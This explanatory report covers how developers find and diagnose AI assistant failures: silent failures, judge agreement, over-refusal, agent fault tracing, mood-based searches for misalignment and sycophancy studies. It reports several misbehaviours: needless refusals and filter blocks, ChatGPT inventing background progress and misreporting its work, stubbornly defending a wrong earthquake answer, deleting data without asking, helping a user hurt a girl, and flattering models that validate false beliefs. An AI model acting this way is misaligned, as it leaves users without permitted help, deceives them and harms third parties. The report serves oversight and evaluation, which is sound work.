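In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. Among the longer conversations, the share of failures that users never signal falls to 50%.

Potts and Sudhof's figures imply that single-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although they argue otherwise. Only 13,189 failures in the whole sample came with any overt sign, counting both visible and mixed ones. If half of the failures in longer conversations were invisible, those conversations contained at most 13,189 invisible failures, one for each visible or mixed failure. The other invisible failures, at least 36,179 or about 73% of the total, must have come from conversations in which the user wrote once.

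Silent exits may also have inflated the failure count. The 13 user signals in the tag report included abandoning the thread, so an exit could count towards a verdict of failure. Yet just over half of the abandoned queries that Hwang and colleagues studied had succeeded. The judges also had trouble recognising these exits. When Opus and GPT-5.4 read the conversations directly, they agreed on whether to apply the label "unexplained exit" in only 49% of cases, barely better than chance.

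The exclusion of refusals also complicates the 79% figure. Users know when they have been flatly refused, but many presumably left without saying so, and the judges would have called those failures invisible. Including refusals might therefore have raised the figure, even though the users knew about the failures.

A single viral prompt template may account for a good part of the sample. In a follow-up study of about 27,000 WildChat conversations, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found 4,335 that used variations of a template for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The template spread in 2023 and seems to have worked badly with the models of the time. All the examples date from before October 2024, and they make up about a quarter of the conversations sampled from that period. The 100,000 conversations come from the same collection and overlapping months,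 so the template is probably common among them too. People kept using it for more than a year, which suggests that some of them were satisfied with results that the judges counted as failures.

The 94% agreement between judges is weaker support than it looks, because it measures how consistently two models interpret the same report, and the report may be wrong. The models agreed much less on the tags used to produce the report. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.49 on whether an answer contained a factual error, 0.55 on whether it missed the user's intention, and 0.21 on whether the assistant went ahead without asking for clarification it needed.

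Even agreement between judges who read the original text would not prove them right, because they may share the same blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

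effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Three judges provided 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, judges' worth of independent evidence, so the second and third together added less than half a judge's worth.

Two of the three models that tagged the WildChat conversations came from Anthropic, and it is unclear whether this makes the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models from the same developer share more of their errors. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different developers as between models from Google alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two types of AI judge on grading tasks and found that the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels.

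Potts and Sudhof also have a commercial interest in the subject. Their company, Bigspin AI, analyses real conversations to find such failures, according to TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently*.

About half of Microsoft's abandoned queries were successes. If the same were true of the supposed invisible failures, the rest would still make up 65% of the failures in the whole sample and a third of those in longer conversations. The judges may also have missed errors that none of them could recognise, and most of those would be invisible to users as well. A large share of failures therefore probably draw no complaint. The exact share is much less certain, especially for other assistants, because WildChat's users may not represent ordinary production traffic.

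The ranking of the types is even less reliable. In the first version of the paper, which used a different judge and labelling method, the most common type was a conversation that drifted away from what the user wanted, and unexplained exits were not especially common.

### Errors that users can and cannot detect

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), and 70% said that generative AI gets things wrong at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, for example against other websites. People may well overstate how often they check, but someone who finds the right answer on another website has little reason to go back and tell the assistant it was wrong.

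People also check answers selectively. In interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of participants said they did not verify answers at all, and one said they verified an answer only when it seemed wrong or unclear. Someone who does this will catch clumsy errors but miss plausible ones. Several others checked consistently, particularly for academic or professional work.

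Trust makes plausible errors harder to catch. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants used a chatbot to help them find answers to questions. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, but more likely to when it was correct. Trusting users therefore do better with a reliable assistant but are less likely to notice its remaining mistakes, and so to report them.

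The follow-up study by Potts and Sudhof suggests that the visibility of failures also depends on the user's skill. An AI judge rated how skilfully each user worked with the assistant. Conversations with the most skilled users failed more often than those with the least skilled (64% against 24%), partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled. The comparison is partly circular, because the judge counted refining an answer over several messages as a mark of skill and passive acceptance as a lack of it, so a user could get a higher skill rating for objecting to a bad answer.

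Whether a user notices a failure depends partly on the subject, because some answers are easier to check than others. A programmer can run the code and see an error message within seconds, while a tenant who asked about a notice period may not discover that the answer was wrong until the landlord keeps the deposit. In the first version of *Invisible Failures*, software development was the only one of the ten largest fields in which visible failures were much more common than chance would predict.

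### What a search for complaints would return

If the labels are right, a developer who reads every complaint in the 100,000 conversations will find 13,189 of the 62,557 failures. Software that looks for complaints will find fewer. With the 58% recall that Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported for their 2024 detector, it would find about 7,650, or 12% of all failures.

Software error reports do not make up for the feedback users don't give. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that runs several checks on an AI agent's sessions, including one for technical errors. At least one check flagged 55 of 107 sessions, but the check for technical errors flagged only 6, so a developer relying on it alone would have missed 89% of the flagged sessions. Users' next messages, when they sent any, were more informative. Users repeated their request 51.5% of the time after a failed turn, compared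 with 12.6% after a successful one.

The failures users report also differ in kind from the ones they don't. When Opus reviewed failures for the first version of *Invisible Failures*, it attributed 20% of the visible ones mainly to a lack of ability, compared with 1% to 5% for most of the invisible types. These are one model's judgements, but they fit the rest of the evidence. People notice when code doesn't run, but they often fail to notice when an answer rests on a wrong guess about what they meant. A developer who set priorities by counting complaints would probably spend a lot of time on broken code and very little on misunderstood requests.

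## Telling a capability gap from an unclear request, a refusal and misalignment

The developer has to work out why a conversation failed, because a change that fixes one cause may do nothing for another. For example, making a model less cautious won't help a person whose file never finished uploading. The conversation alone is rarely enough to identify the cause.

### Seven explanations for one bad answer

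Suppose a laboratory technician at a school asks an assistant, "Under our lab's rules, how much bleach do I add to used bacterial culture before I pour it away?" The assistant replies with a paragraph about wearing gloves, following local rules and asking the safety officer, but gives no amount. The technician writes that this doesn't answer the question, and leaves. Any of these causes could have produced the exchange:

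| Cause | What it means | How it would explain this conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The user left out something the answer depends on | The amount depends on the volume of liquid and the strength of the bleach |
| Missing information or tools | The request is clear, but the model lacks a document, current data or a tool | The model has never seen the lab's rules |
| Capability gap | The model cannot do the task reliably even when the request is clear and nothing blocks it | The model has the rules but cannot work out the dilution |
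| Correct refusal | The developer's rules tell the model to decline | The developer restricts advice on handling bacteria |
| Over-refusal | The model or a filter declines a request that the developer's rules permit | The word "bacterial" was enough to make the model withhold the amount |
| Fault in the product | Something around the model goes wrong | The technician attached the rules, but the upload failed |
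| Misalignment | The model departs from what the developer intends, though it could have behaved otherwise | The model could have given the amount, but its training rewarded vague, cautious answers |

The categories overlap. A model that over-refuses also departs from what its developer intends, but over-refusal is easier to recognise than most misalignment and has its own fixes. If a separate filter blocks the request, the model may never have processed it.

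Some reviewers would call the assistant's answer to the technician a refusal, although the assistant never declined. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of needless refusals, had human reviewers count a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core information. That definition works for measuring what users receive, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a model that didn't know the amount could have given the same answer.

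### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can separate the causes by rerunning the request under different conditions and seeing which change helps. This requires a way to recognise a right answer, which here is the amount that the lab's rules prescribe.

1. Check for a safety filter and for faults in the product. The developer's records should show whether a filter intervened, which model wrote the reply and whether an attachment arrived. If all of that is in order, the cause lies in the request, the information supplied or the model.
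2. Sample the answer many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. If most attempts succeed, the user was unlucky. If most fail, bad luck is no longer a good explanation.
3. Restate the request clearly, adding what the user left out and changing nothing else. If the success rate stays low, the wording alone was not the cause.
4. Supply the missing document or tool, again changing nothing else. If the success rate stays low, the lack of it alone was not the cause.
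5. Try a stronger model with the same inputs. If it succeeds, the inputs were sufficient, and the original model becomes the likely problem. If it fails too, the task may be impossible as posed.
6. Compare the behaviour with the developer's published rules. This separates correct refusals from over-refusals, and nobody can call a behaviour misaligned without doing it.

Repeated sampling matters for refusals as well as for wrong answers. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, to six models. Jordan then retried each refused prompt four times, except the openly harmful ones. Each model refused between 9 and 144 prompts on some of these attempts and answered them on others.

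For the technician's request, the developer might get these (invented) results:

| Change to the original request | Attempts that gave the right amount |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 |
| Volume and bleach strength stated | 3 of 20 |
| Lab's rules supplied | 18 of 20 |

With 20 attempts, 2 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 32%, and 18 successes with a rate from about 68% to 99%. These ranges are far apart, so the file clearly helps, but the difference between 2 and 3 successes could easily be chance. The wording didn't matter because the rules give a proportion that works for any volume. The two successes without the file were probably lucky guesses, since the model couldn't know which proportion this lab uses.

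So the cause is missing information. If the records show that the technician attached the rules and the upload failed, the fault is in the product. A developer who only fixes the upload could still overlook a later problem, much as Kantor's method for tracing missing books recorded only the first thing that went wrong. For instance, the tests explain why the model didn't give the amount, but not why it wrote a vague paragraph instead of asking to see the rules.

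Suppose the file had raised the success rate to only 4 in 20, while a stronger model with the same file got 19 in 20. This would suggest a capability gap, though the weaker model might also be holding back because the question mentions bacteria. The developer could give it a question that needs the same arithmetic but doesn't mention bacteria, such as how to dilute a floor cleaner according to an attached sheet. If the weaker model gets that right 19 times in 20, arithmetic isn't the problem and over-refusal is the better explanation.

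*RefusalBench* (2025) uses a similar control to test whether models decline to answer when they should. One of its two tests takes 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly from a source passage, then alters the passages. If a model responds wrongly with an altered passage, the difficulty of the original question is unlikely to be the reason.

### Why "can, but did not" takes more evidence than "cannot"

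A capability gap is a task that the model can't do *reliably*. Repeated failure on a clear request, with the right inputs and no filter in the way, is enough to diagnose one, even if the model occasionally succeeds. A developer doesn't need to show that the model can never do the task, which is almost impossible to prove because some untried wording might work. Even 20 failures in a row prove little about that, since a model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 20 times in a row.

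Calling a failure "can, but did not" requires evidence that the model could have succeeded in the situation it was in. The 18 successes with the lab's rules don't show this, because the model did not have those rules the first time. The developer also has to show that the model tends to fail this way and didn't just have one unlucky attempt, and that the failure breaks the rules the model is meant to follow.

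The most convincing evidence comes from a change that shouldn't affect ability. Suppose the model has the lab's rules and gives the right amount in 19 of 20 attempts when the user mentions that a colleague will check the answer, but in only 5 of 20 when the user doesn't. The model can do the task, but how often it does so depends on something that shouldn't matter. Even then, the developer should try several phrasings, in case one happened to make the task clearer.

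An analyst outside the company may also not know whether the developer caused the failure on purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that, without notifying the user, made the model less effective at developing frontier language models, including at building training systems. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage in the 319-page system card that disclosed this.

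A user who got a weak answer because of these safeguards would reasonably have suspected a capability gap. A researcher who saw the model do better on similar tasks might have suspected misalignment, even though Anthropic intended the weaker answer. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reports that the company apologised after an outcry and said it would make the safeguards visible.

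### Checking the filters against a second opinion

A developer can also look for over-refusal across a whole log. Complaints are a poor guide to it because some are about justified refusals. In 2024, Anthropic instead used Clio, its system for grouping similar conversations, to look for errors in its classifiers for detecting and blocking harmful conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each a concern score from 1 to 5. For every cluster of similar conversations, they compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other. They then inspected the clusters where the two measures diverged. A high flag rate with a low concern score suggested false alarms, and the reverse suggested harmful conversations that the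 classifiers had missed.

The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, possibly because these contain a lot of personal information, as do attempts to track people. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security or networking, conversations about choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

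Comparing averages can hide errors that cancel out. If the classifiers wrongly flag 50 conversations in a cluster and miss 50 harmful ones, the cluster's flag rate looks right. Tamkin and colleagues also treated the concern score as the correct answer, so they could not find mistakes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared with the classifiers. Some flags served only for monitoring, so a person whose résumé triggered one may still have got the help they wanted.

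Anthropic now has Claude assess all of its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The system adds a short instruction after each response, and Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful and whether it refused. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method is meant to catch misuse, though the results have also helped to improve other classifiers. A developer could search the same records for requests that Claude marked as harmless but refused. That search would probably miss many over-refusals, because a model that mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one may well repeat the mistake when it assesses the conversation.

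### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

Current models rarely refuse harmless requests. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of the refusals were on prompts related to chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

The refusal rate can be far higher on harmless requests that look dangerous, and it depends heavily on who collected the requests. In Jordan's tests from August 2026, refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, a collection from 2023, and from 15.2% to 45.2% on the newer FalseReject. A developer who used only XSTest would conclude that models had nearly stopped refusing such requests.

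Jordan also counted refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider's filter. Of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 refused 6.2% and the filter blocked 17.4%, so the filter caused nearly three-quarters of what a user would experience as refusals. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the model's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model. Both findings can be right if Anthropic measured the model without the filter.

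Fable 5 shows how large the filter's share can be. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal by the model itself in most areas of its usage policy. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model answered the blocked questions. The technician might have received a poor answer from that model and concluded that Fable 5 had little knowledge of laboratory work.

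In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which reduced these switches by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither percentage shows how many of the remaining interventions are mistakes.

Some refusals of benign requests are intentional. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of its greater cybersecurity skills, and expected the filters to keep blocking some benign uses. Whether these count as over-refusals depends on which rules are applied, since the usage policy may permit a request that the company has knowingly set its filter to block. Reducing harmful answers can also increase needless refusals. On a set of cybersecurity coding tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet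 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

Filters also complicate capability tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 before its launch, an older model answered roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. The company included those answers in Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

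The software around a model can cause problems even when no filter is involved. Teams that used Claude Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise reported significant operational problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, which links these problems to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model's ability.

### Finding the cause in an agent's records

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools and documents, and one early mistake can make several later steps look wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the record of a task may contain hundreds of steps, which makes tracing the cause by hand very laborious.

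*TRACE*, an Amazon system published in August 2026, is designed to find the cause of a user's complaint automatically. One language model looks for signs of dissatisfaction. Another compares what the user expected with what the agent delivered, then searches backwards through the record for the earliest step that could have introduced the error. A third checks this diagnosis against the agent's files and recommends a change for a person to approve.

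In the main example in *TRACE*, an employee asks an agent to check a consultancy's $45,000 invoice. The agent approves it because a written procedure requires extra review only for invoices above $50,000. The company had lowered that limit to $25,000 months earlier, but nobody had updated the procedure. Every tool runs without an error, and the mistake becomes apparent only when the employee returns to complain about an audit finding. *TRACE* identifies the outdated procedure, finds the newer policy and recommends a correction.

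The researchers tested the system on 60 synthetic records, each with a fault they had planted:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Named the step where the error began | 72.7% |
| Had that step among its top three | 85% |
| Recommended the right kind of change to the right file | 82% |
| Named the step where the error began, in ten complex records | 40% |

(No whole number of records out of 60 gives 72.7%, so the researchers may have scored fewer.)

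Reading the files helped most with faults in the agent's knowledge base. Users may complain in the same way about an outdated entry, which needs updating, and a missing entry, which needs writing. The system chose correctly between such changes 83% of the time when it read the files and 33% when it relied on the conversation record alone.

These results probably overstate how well the system would do on real complaints. Both the system and a language model with a one-line instruction detected dissatisfaction perfectly in the synthetic records, but detectors make many mistakes on real conversations. The researchers also did not rerun the tasks with the recommended changes, so the 82% measures only agreement with the planted fault.

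*TRACE* can diagnose six kinds of fault, all in the material around the model, such as outdated procedures, wrong tool descriptions and failed retrieval. It has no category for an unclear request, a refusal, a capability gap or misalignment. In the invoice example, a database result showed that the purchasing department's approval was still pending, and the agent ignored it. *TRACE* attributes this to the outdated procedure. A careful clerk might have noticed the pending approval anyway, but *TRACE* cannot classify the agent's oversight as a fault in the model.

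*ReCast* (2026) has the opposite restriction, because it considers only the model's own actions as possible causes. Its test is similar to supplying the technician's missing file. It replaces one action with a correct one, keeps everything before it the same, and reruns the task from there. The cause is the earliest action whose correction turns the failure into a success. In the invoice example, *ReCast* could not identify the outdated procedure as the cause. It would have to attribute the failure to something the agent did, such as failing to look up the current policy.

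The definition specifies the earliest action because correcting a later one may also prevent the failure. If the agent had stopped when it saw the pending approval, the employee would have avoided the audit finding, even though the error began earlier. *SIRCA* (2026) notes that looking only at how each step affects the final result makes it hard to separate the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on.

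Other evidence suggests that AI judges are not yet good at locating the decisive step in a failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, reports that even leading models did very badly on Who&When, a benchmark for this task. The reference answers used for scoring can also be debatable. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators labelled the steps that contributed to each failure. They had to discuss some cases until they agreed, because either a reasoning error or an unhelpful tool result could have caused the failure.

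## Finding misalignment through how users react

A developer can diagnose a failure by rerunning the request, but must first find the conversation where it happened. To find misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for, OpenAI looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. This has exposed faults that would be hard to spot any other way, but it can miss misbehaviour that users enjoy or never notice.

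### How the judges search

Sheahan describes the method as a sequence that AI judges carry out on past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it:

1. A judge looks for conversations in which the user grows more upset, discouraged or annoyed. The user doesn't have to complain openly.
2. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused the change.
3. If so, it explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user.
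4. AI models group similar explanations and summarise each group, so that researchers can see which faults recur.

Nobody tells the judges which faults to expect. As a check, Sheahan compared their findings on three models with what people already knew about them. Tone made up a larger share of GPT-5's faults than of GPT-4o's, which matched public complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. GPT-5 also made fewer untrue statements. The judges found GPT-5.1 more honest and better at following instructions than GPT-5, as OpenAI's internal tests had. The comparison shows that the method picks up real differences between models, but not how many faults it misses.

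### What three users knew

In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't work between messages. The user waited for hours, asking it to go faster and where the work was. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it couldn't do what it had promised. The judge inferred from the contradictions that the earlier claims were false.

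In another case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and confidently gave the location and magnitude of a different, weaker earthquake. The user questioned this several times, but ChatGPT stood by its answer each time and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in their area.

The third example is the Excel macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. The judge rated this a minor violation of OpenAI's rules, under which the model should state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate.

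Each case began with an ordinary limitation: a missing ability, an outdated source or an ambiguous request. The judges called the behaviour misaligned because ChatGPT then invented progress, hid its uncertainty or guessed without asking.

Besides showing their frustration, the users supplied information that a judge reading only ChatGPT's answers would not have had. One knew that hours had passed with no result, one had felt the ground shake, and one had run the code. The method therefore seems likely to work best when the user can find out independently that the answer is wrong, and says so.

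### What "twice as likely" leaves out

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Sheahan doesn't report how often either group broke the rules or how often moods worsened, so we can't tell what share of the conversations flagged this way would contain violations (precision), or what share of all violations they would include (recall).

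Suppose that the user's mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations. Both rows of this invented table fit the reported result:

| Violation rate, other conversations | Violation rate, mood worsens | Violations in the 5,000 | Violations in the other 95,000 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 100 | 950 | 2% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 2,000 | 19,000 | 40% | 9.5% |

In the first row, 49 of every 50 conversations with a worsening mood contain no violation. Recall is the same in both rows because it depends only on how common worsening moods are. If moods worsened in 20,000 conversations instead of 5,000, recall would be 33%.

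Some individual faults are known to be rare. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to be working in the background in 8.3 of every 100,000 replies, and presented uncertain information as certain in about 247. If false claims of background work were only twice as common where users' moods worsen, a judge would still have to read about 6,000 of those replies to find one. An average across all violations hides differences between faults. The real increase for false claims of background work is probably much larger than double, because people who wait hours for nothing get annoyed. For concealed uncertainty, the increase may be much smaller, since most users can't notice it.

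Conversation length may also explain some of the doubling. A user's mood can't visibly worsen in a conversation with one user message, and a long conversation gives the assistant more chances to break a rule. Sheahan reports no comparison between conversations of similar length.

### Can judges read the reaction?

The argument for the method has three premises:

- Misaligned behaviour fails to benefit the user.
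- Users who don't benefit react in ways that show in the conversation.
- AI judges can recognise the reaction and work out what caused it.

The evidence is fairly good for the last of these. Sheahan tested judges on a mixture of real conversations and ones in which people had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. The judges scored each fault's severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7. GPT-5's scores were closer to those of human experts than o3's were, and o3's were closer than those of o1, the oldest of the three models. The same order held for F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

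F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A judge needs high precision and high recall to get a good F1 score. The stronger judges did better mainly because their recall was higher. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not good enough for this work, and expects detection to keep improving as models do.

Problems were more common in the test than they are in real traffic, so the judges' precision would be lower in practice. Similarly, a larger share of the alarms from a detector of out-of-scope requests are false when such requests are rare.

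*GAUGE* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings of user satisfaction with people's. Three people rated 150 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks for simulated users. Two AI judges' ratings had correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the human ratings, about as high as the agreement among the humans.

Finer distinctions are harder for both people and AI judges. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people read pairs of dialogues and chose the one the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. Two people agreed with each other 47% of the time, and people agreed with the AI judges 59% of the time.

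AI judges do much worse if they have to guess how a user felt from the assistant's output alone. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges tried to predict which parts of a personalised research tool's output its users had liked. They had the same background material as the users, plus examples, but did no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. This supports Sheahan's decision to start from users' reactions. But real users often reveal little about how they feel, and the detectors Saito and colleagues tested were at best about twice as good as random flagging at finding answers users had marked as dissatisfying.

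### When the user benefits and someone else pays

The premise that misaligned behaviour fails to benefit the user is weaker, because some of a developer's rules protect other people. A model that breaks one of those rules may give the user exactly what they asked for, and users sometimes praise the model for it.

One of Sheahan's own examples shows the problem. A user wanted to make a girl they were interested in cry, and ChatGPT helped, going along with increasingly harsh tactics. The rule it broke protects the girl, who had no part in the conversation. The judges found the case only because the user became anxious about whether she would reply.

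In the other, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the message contained pleas about the writer's distress, which it took as signs that the user was distressed. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch" and regards the case as probable misuse by the user, not misalignment.

The same thing can happen in ordinary quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI model, which took their side, or one that did not. The first group became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than the second. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers more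 highly (by about 9%, according to the study's 2025 preprint). Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, whose mood no AI judge will see.

Such agreement was common in the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

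### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The remaining premise is that users who don't benefit will react. In the *GAUGE* transcripts, the agent had failed at its task in 57.5% of the conversations where people rated the user as satisfied. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so a user's apparent satisfaction did not indicate whether the task had succeeded. These users were simulated and may be easier to please than real ones, but OpenAI had a similar experience with real users when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic.

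OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training scores, alongside other signals such as whether an answer is correct and whether it follows the rules. OpenAI believes that the ratings and the update's other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

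The small user trial before release had much the same weakness as the training, because OpenAI judged the results by users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their usage. All of these can reward a model for being agreeable.

User feedback probably contributed to the fault, but it also helped expose it after the general release, which led OpenAI to restore the previous version. OpenAI doesn't say what the later feedback consisted of, but some people find flattery irritating, and a general release reaches many more of them than a small trial does. A search for worsening moods might have found the fault through these users, but it would have underestimated how many people were affected, because those who enjoyed the flattery would have looked satisfied.

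### How users rated disempowering conversations

Anthropic has studied a kind of harm that users may welcome. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows whether this happened, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

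They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

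Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations has severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. The risk to beliefs most often came from Claude agreeing too readily with something the user already suspected. In some conversations, Claude told people they were right to think they were under surveillance and treated everyday events, such as technical glitches, as proof.

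To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms were more likely than average to have a thumbs-up.

Ratings were mixed in conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and then regretted it. A typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of distorted actions like these, or of distorted value judgements, got fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got more. Most of these users went on believing it, even though some had ended relationships or lost money.

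This fits the pattern in Sheahan's examples. People who regretted a message had seen how it was received and brought that information back to the conversation, while people who believed something false had learned nothing that would make them object.

These ratings are limited evidence. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some people may also want to hand over decisions.

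A user's rating can also differ from their mood. Someone who becomes convinced that they are being followed might give Claude a thumbs-up for taking them seriously while sounding more frightened with every message. OpenAI's judges could notice the fear, but a count of ratings would not show it. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on ratings than against Sheahan's method, although neither would detect a user who is mistaken but calm and happy.

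### Using mood only to choose where to look

Sheahan responds to the worry about flattery by saying that OpenAI doesn't treat users' mood as "a goal or optimization target". It uses mood to choose which conversations to examine, and a judge then has to identify something the assistant did wrong. With GPT-4o, users' approval went directly into the training scores. If OpenAI keeps to this distinction, a model isn't rewarded for making people feel good or penalized when a correct refusal angers a user.

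This deals with the danger of training on mood, but the search still misses some faults, and over time those omissions could also shape the model indirectly. Suppose two faults occur in 1,000 conversations each, and one upsets half of the users while the other upsets 2%. Judges that recognise every fault they look at will report 500 cases of the first and 20 of the second, so the developer will probably fix the first. After several rounds, the remaining faults will mostly be ones that users enjoy or don't notice, even though nobody trained the model to please them. A developer who treats fewer reported cases as progress could even mistake a more flattering model for a better one.

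Ordinary training may not remove the remaining faults. Preference models score answers during training, and Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answers. These were about as likely to be disempowering as answers chosen at random.

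Developers can also examine conversations without waiting for users to react. Sharma and colleagues did this and found harmful conversations that users had liked, but they had to define the three kinds of harm in advance. Sheahan's judges don't need such a list, and they could read a random sample of conversations in the same open-ended way. OpenAI must have already checked some conversations in which the mood didn't worsen, because it calculated that violations were twice as likely when it did. Reading at random therefore seems practical, since the judges would have to read only about twice as many conversations for each violation they came across. They would recognise fewer of those violations, though, because in cases like the deleted rows the user's reaction reveals the fault.

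## Turning collected failures into tests and failure rates

After trying to fix a failure, a developer wants to know whether the next model still makes the mistake and how often users will run into it. Conversations that went wrong are useful for checking the fix, but ordinary conversations, most of which went fine, are a better starting point for estimating how often the mistake will occur.

### Saved failures as a test set

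Developers usually save the prompts that caused trouble. For example, if an assistant wrote a macro that deletes whole rows without asking, the developer keeps the conversation up to the user's request, has each new model write the next reply, and grades it. OpenAI's challenging prompts are test sets of this kind, and OpenAI uses the results in its system cards and in deciding whether to launch a model. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 3 December 2026) still lists fixed test sets as the way OpenAI measures known risks.

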